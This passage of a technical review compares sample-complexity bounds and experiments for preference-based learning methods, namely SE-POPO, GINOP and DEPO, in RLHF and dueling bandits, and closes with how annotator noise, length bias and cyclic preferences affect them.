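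The comparison policy therefore has to be good enough that the current policy can't be far ahead of it. SE-POPO builds such a policy in stages. It starts with the reference model as the comparison policy, runs POPO for T rounds, and uses the result as the comparison policy for the next stage. Even a poor comparison policy allows some progress. If the best response beats the reference almost every time, and POPO gets within 10 percentage points of that win rate, its response wins about 90% of the time and has a reward about 2.2 higher than the reference. The proof relies on a gain of only 1 per stage, so about R_max stages bring the comparison policy's reward within 1 of the best response's for most prompts. In the last stage, a policy whose win rate is close to the best response's is therefore also close to it in reward.

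The total number of comparisons is at most of order

d R_max⁷ log(|R|/δ) / ε²,

up to logarithmic factors, where |R| is the number of candidate rewards and δ is the allowed probability of failure. The seventh power comes from adding up worst cases. The error in reward contains one factor of R_max from the inequality above, another because errors accumulate over the stages, and a third because a failure may cost the whole range. The number of rounds per stage depends on the square of this error, which gives R_max⁶, and there are about R_max stages.

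The theorem also requires a very small KL penalty and a best policy that isn't too far from the reference model. If the reference model produces the best response with probability e^(−100), a policy that always produces that response has a KL divergence of 100 from the reference, so β must be small enough that the penalty, 100β, is negligible. Probabilities this small are normal for long responses.

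### The assumption of linear preference probabilities

Chen and colleagues prove the bound for choice probabilities that are linear in d known features of the pair. In the Bradley-Terry model, if the reward is a weighted sum of features, the log-odds are linear in the features but the probabilities are not.

For example, let the reward be w times a single feature, and consider two pairs whose features differ by 1 and by 2. If w is 1, people prefer the better response 73.1% and 88.1% of the time, a ratio of 1.21. If w is 3, the figures are 95.3% and 99.8%, a ratio of 1.05. If the probabilities were linear in one feature, the ratio would be the same for every w. The linear description therefore needs more features than the reward does, and the d in the bound may be much larger than the number that determine the reward. Giving every pair its own feature would make any probabilities linear, but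 d would then be the number of pairs.

An appendix replaces d with a more general coefficient, which measures how large errors on new comparisons can be when errors on past comparisons are small. This removes the linearity assumption but leaves open how large the coefficient is for Bradley-Terry rewards. If the coefficient grows exponentially with the reward range, so does the bound.

### What the SE-POPO experiments tested

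Chen and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three iterations, with labels from a separate reward model. They compared SE-POPO with XPO and with iterative DPO, which has no exploration bonus. AlpacaEval 2 uses a language model as the judge, and its length-controlled score corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. The scores in the last two columns come from the same reward model that labeled the training data.

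| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Win rate on AlpacaEval prompts | Win rate on held-out training prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SE-POPO | 40.1 | 92.4% | 73.3% |
| XPO | 38.2 | 91.8% | 73.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 36.1 | 91.3% | 72.4% |

SE-POPO's clearest advantage is on AlpacaEval 2, although Chen and colleagues warn that benchmarks with a different judge reveal little about how well the training works. With the training judge, SE-POPO beats XPO by less than one percentage point. Chen and colleagues chose the bonus weights for both methods by their performance on AlpacaEval, which may inflate their scores there.

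These runs don't test the staged comparison policy. For practical reasons, both responses came from the latest policy, and the bonus was a simplified version that lowers the probability of one of them relative to the reference model. A separate, more relevant experiment used iterative DPO to compare drawing both responses from the current policy with drawing the second from the initial model.

The published table for this experiment probably has two values swapped. After the third iteration, it lists an average reward of −2.63 when both responses came from the current policy and −0.02 when one came from the initial model. The text describes the opposite pattern, and the main results give −0.02 for ordinary iterative DPO, which draws both responses from the current policy.

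With that correction, the average reward rose from −3.35 to −0.02 between the second and third iterations when both responses came from the current policy, but only from −4.09 to −2.63 when one came from the initial model. Win rates against the initial model after the third iteration were much closer, at 91.2% and 89.4%. As in the example with rewards of 8 and 10, win rates against a weak opponent barely reflected the difference in reward.

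### Preference bandits

Statisticians and computer scientists study a simpler version of the problem under the name of dueling bandits, or preference-based bandits. In each round the learner picks two options from a known set and sees which one a person prefers. A round's regret is usually the best option's reward minus the average reward of the chosen pair. (Weak regret counts only the better of the two.)

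*On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) reviews the earlier bounds. When the reward is a weighted sum of d features, several algorithms from 2021 to 2024 have regret bounds of order κd√T. The factor κ had already appeared in bounds for logistic bandits, where the learner shows one option and the person accepts or rejects it, with the log-odds of acceptance equal to the option's reward. Early bounds there grew as κ√T, but later work replaced κ in the main term with the slope of the sigmoid at the best option.

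For a logistic bandit, the sigmoid's slope at the best option can still be tiny. If people accept that option 99.3% of the time, its reward is 5, the slope is 0.0066, and the regret in units of reward is proportional to d√(T/0.0066), or about 12d√T. When people compare two options, the best pair is the best option and itself, so the reward difference is 0, the slope is 1/4, and the regret is proportional to 2d√T. The flat part of the sigmoid therefore needn't matter when learning from comparisons, once the learner has found good options.

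### How GINOP picks pairs

Ben Yahmed and colleagues propose an algorithm called GINOP (Generic INformative OPtimism), which picks both options together. In each round it takes three steps.

1. It fits a reward f̂ to all past comparisons by maximum likelihood and keeps every other candidate reward whose loss is not much higher.
2. For each pair, it finds the largest disagreement among these plausible rewards about the reward difference between x and x′. This is the uncertainty ω(x, x′).
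3. It picks the pair with the highest value of f̂(x) + f̂(x′) + ω(x, x′).

Suppose the estimated rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1.8 and 0. The uncertainty is 0.5 for A and B, and 3 for either of them against C. The scores are 4.3 for A and B, 5 for A and C, and 4.8 for B and C, so GINOP selects A and C. If the estimates stay the same and the uncertainty for pairs with C falls below 2.3, it selects A and B. Once the uncertainty for A and B falls below 0.2, it pairs A with itself, because that pair scores 4 with no uncertainty.

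This rule keeps the regret of each round below ω(x, x′). Let b be the best option. If the true reward is among the plausible ones, b is better than x by at most the estimated difference plus ω(b, x), and the same holds for x′. GINOP chose the pair x and x′ over b and x′, so

f̂(b) − f̂(x) ≤ ω(x, x′) − ω(b, x′),

and likewise f̂(b) − f̂(x′) ≤ ω(x, x′) − ω(b, x). When we add everything up, the terms with b cancel, and twice the round's regret is at most 2ω(x, x′).

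### The locally sensitive eluder dimension

The standard tool for analyzing how quickly the uncertainty shrinks is the eluder dimension. This is roughly the number of times in a row that an option can still surprise the learner, meaning that some candidate reward is nearly right about everything the learner has seen but wrong about that option.

Ben Yahmed and colleagues cite a 2025 theorem that the usual version of this dimension must grow with κ for Bradley-Terry-type models. The general coefficient in Chen and colleagues' appendix is closely related, so it could bring back the exponential factor they removed, though the theorem doesn't prove that it does.

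The new version measures surprises differently. A pair counts as new if some candidate reward has a total excess loss of at most ε² on the earlier pairs but satisfies

slope at the true difference × (error in the reward difference)² > ε²

on this one. An error of 1 contributes 0.25 for two equally good options but only 0.000045 if their rewards differ by 10. The loss on past comparisons is insensitive to errors about very unequal pairs in the same way, so both conditions now use the same scale. For a reward with d features, the dimension is proportional to d, up to a logarithm, and κ doesn't appear.

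The proof then has to account for the rounds in which the learner compares very unequal options. In such a round at least one option is far from the best, so the round itself adds a lot to the regret. Ben Yahmed and colleagues show that the slope at the chosen pair can be below 1/4 by at most half the round's regret. This leads to an inequality for the total regret,

regret ≤ a + b√regret,

where a is of order 2d√T and b² is of order κd³. The regret is therefore at most a constant multiple of a + b², or, up to logarithms,

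2d√T + κd³.

In simulations with 30 options and 2,000 rounds, GINOP had lower regret than most of the algorithms it was compared with for linear, smooth and neural-network rewards. The exception was a 2025 algorithm for smooth rewards, which performed about as well and whose regret bound also has no κ in its main term.

### Are comparisons as efficient as direct rewards?

Ben Yahmed and colleagues conclude that learning from preferences is as statistically efficient as learning by observing the reward directly. With direct observations, the regret for d features is also of order d√T, so the claim holds when T is large enough for this term to dominate.

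The term κd³ doesn't grow with T, but it can be very large. With 10 features and a reward range of 10, it is about 22 million, while the main term is 20√T. The main term overtakes it only after about 1.2 trillion comparisons. Since each round can lose at most 10 units of reward, the bound gives no information until about 2.2 million comparisons. For a reward range of 2, these two comparison counts fall to about 230,000 and 4,800.

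The table compares three guarantees for 10 features and an average shortfall of 0.1, with all constants and logarithmic factors set to 1. For GINOP, it uses only the larger of the two terms. For SE-POPO, it uses 10 for the logarithm of the number of candidate rewards in the bound.

| Reward range | Earlier bandit bounds, (κd/ε)² | GINOP | SE-POPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 900,000 | 95,000 | 1.3 million |
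| 10 | 5 × 10¹² | 2 × 10⁸ | 10¹¹ |
| 30 | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10¹⁴ |

SE-POPO's polynomial bound is lower than GINOP's only when the range exceeds about 21, and this threshold could be higher because SE-POPO's d may be much larger. At a reward difference of 21, people would choose the worse option about once in a billion comparisons. When the range is small enough that people still sometimes choose the worse option, removing κ from the main term lowers the bound more than replacing the exponential with a seventh power.

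These figures are all upper bounds, and the algorithms may need far fewer comparisons in practice. In simulations, GINOP learned within 2,000 rounds. But for someone who can collect 100,000 labels and has a reward range of 10, the theory doesn't yet show that comparisons are as good as direct rewards, which would need about 40,000 observations by the same rough calculation.

The known lower bounds don't settle how much of this is necessary. Ben Yahmed and colleagues cite a 2024 result that no algorithm can guarantee regret below a constant multiple of d√T when the reward has d features. GINOP's main term matches this up to logarithms, so it can't improve much. But the lower bound doesn't increase with the reward range, so it doesn't show whether regret anything like κd³ or R_max⁷ is unavoidable.

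### Bonuses based on past comparisons

SE-POPO's bonus depends on the policy's estimate of its win rate, which may be unreliable for kinds of responses that people have rarely compared. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DEPO, which adds a term that is larger where past comparisons provide less evidence.

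They represent each response by a list of numbers taken from the language model's internal activations, and each comparison by the difference ψ between two such lists. The matrix V is a multiple of the identity matrix plus the sum of ψψᵀ over all past comparisons. The uncertainty about a new pair is proportional to

√(ψᵀ V⁻¹ ψ).

If V started as the identity matrix and 99 past comparisons all had the same ψ of length 1, this expression is 0.1 for another comparison with that ψ, and 1 for a comparison whose ψ has length 1 but is at right angles to it. DEPO adds this uncertainty to the estimated reward difference inside the sigmoid of the bonus, which encourages the policy to try unfamiliar kinds of response.

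The theory is less of an advance than the title suggests. Zhang and colleagues assume that the reward is linear in the features, which suits the Bradley-Terry model better than assuming linear probabilities. But the main term in their bound on preference regret is then of order e^(O(S)) d√T, where S limits the size of the reward differences, so it again has the exponential factor.

They also give a bound for diverse data, which replaces d√T with √(dT/γ), where γ is the least variation that each round's comparisons provide in any direction. But they assume ψ has length at most 1, so the variation in all d directions adds up to at most 1, and γ can't exceed 1/d. Even at γ = 1/d, √(dT/γ) equals d√T, so the diversity condition can't improve the bound by more than logarithmic factors.

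In experiments that followed the design of Chen and colleagues, DEPO scored 41.6 on AlpacaEval 2 and POPO scored 40.1, with reported uncertainties of 0.6 and 0.7. Their win rates on held-out training prompts were 74.1% and 73.2%. The gains were larger on programming problems, where the program that passed more tests won the comparison. DEPO solved 62.5% of the easy problems and 18.8% of the medium ones, while POPO solved 58.2% and 15.0%. The two were nearly equal on the hard problems.

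Zhang and colleagues also tested the choice of opponent. Average reward after the third iteration was 0.21 when both responses came from the current policy and −2.63 when one came from the initial model. The rewards they list for the version that used the initial model, −4.09 and −2.63, match the corrected reading of Chen and colleagues' table to two decimal places, so they may not be an independent measurement.

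### What these methods require of annotators

The language-model experiments used reward models or program tests to label the comparisons, so none of them tested the methods with human labels. SE-POPO needs new human labels at every stage, although Chen and colleagues note that people could provide them in batches. It also needs a value for R_max to set the number of stages, but developers don't know this value beforehand. The value depends on how consistently people judge, because the Bradley-Terry model measures reward relative to the noise in their judgments.

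Comparing responses with similar rewards makes the estimates less sensitive to careless answers. Suppose people answer at random 10% of the time. If the learner accounts for this, measuring a difference of 10 directly takes more than a thousand times as many comparisons as it would without the random answers. With five steps of 2, the variance rises only from 240/n to about 370/n. If the learner doesn't account for the random answers, the five steps add up to an estimate of 8.4, while the direct comparison gives 2.9.

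Close comparisons are more sensitive to systematic biases. Suppose annotators' liking for long answers adds 0.5 to the log-odds of the longer response. If the shorter response's reward is higher by 5, people still choose it 98.9% of the time. If its reward is higher by only 0.3, they choose it 45% of the time, and the majority is wrong. As the policies improve, more of the comparisons are close, so the learner depends increasingly on judgements in which a small bias can outweigh a real difference in quality.

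Inattention also changes which pairs are best to compare. If annotators notice only a tenth of each difference, as in the example of Xing's model, a reward difference of 2 gives log-odds of only 0.2. The most efficient steps in reward are then ten times as large, and a learner that compares only closely matched pairs wastes labels.

Staged comparisons can also go wrong if preferences are cyclic. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A 60% of the time each, and the comparison policy always produces A. C has the highest win rate against A, so it becomes the next opponent. B then has the highest win rate against C, and A has the highest against B. The learner improves on its opponent at every stage without making overall progress. Detecting the cycle requires data from more than one stage, because each stage compares responses only with the current opponent, not with each other.

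As GINOP's uncertainty shrinks, it increasingly pairs the best option with itself, which adds no regret but gives an annotator nothing to judge. A recommender system could simply show that option. Developers who pay for each label would stop collecting them at that point, so they would need a stopping rule, which a regret bound doesn't provide.
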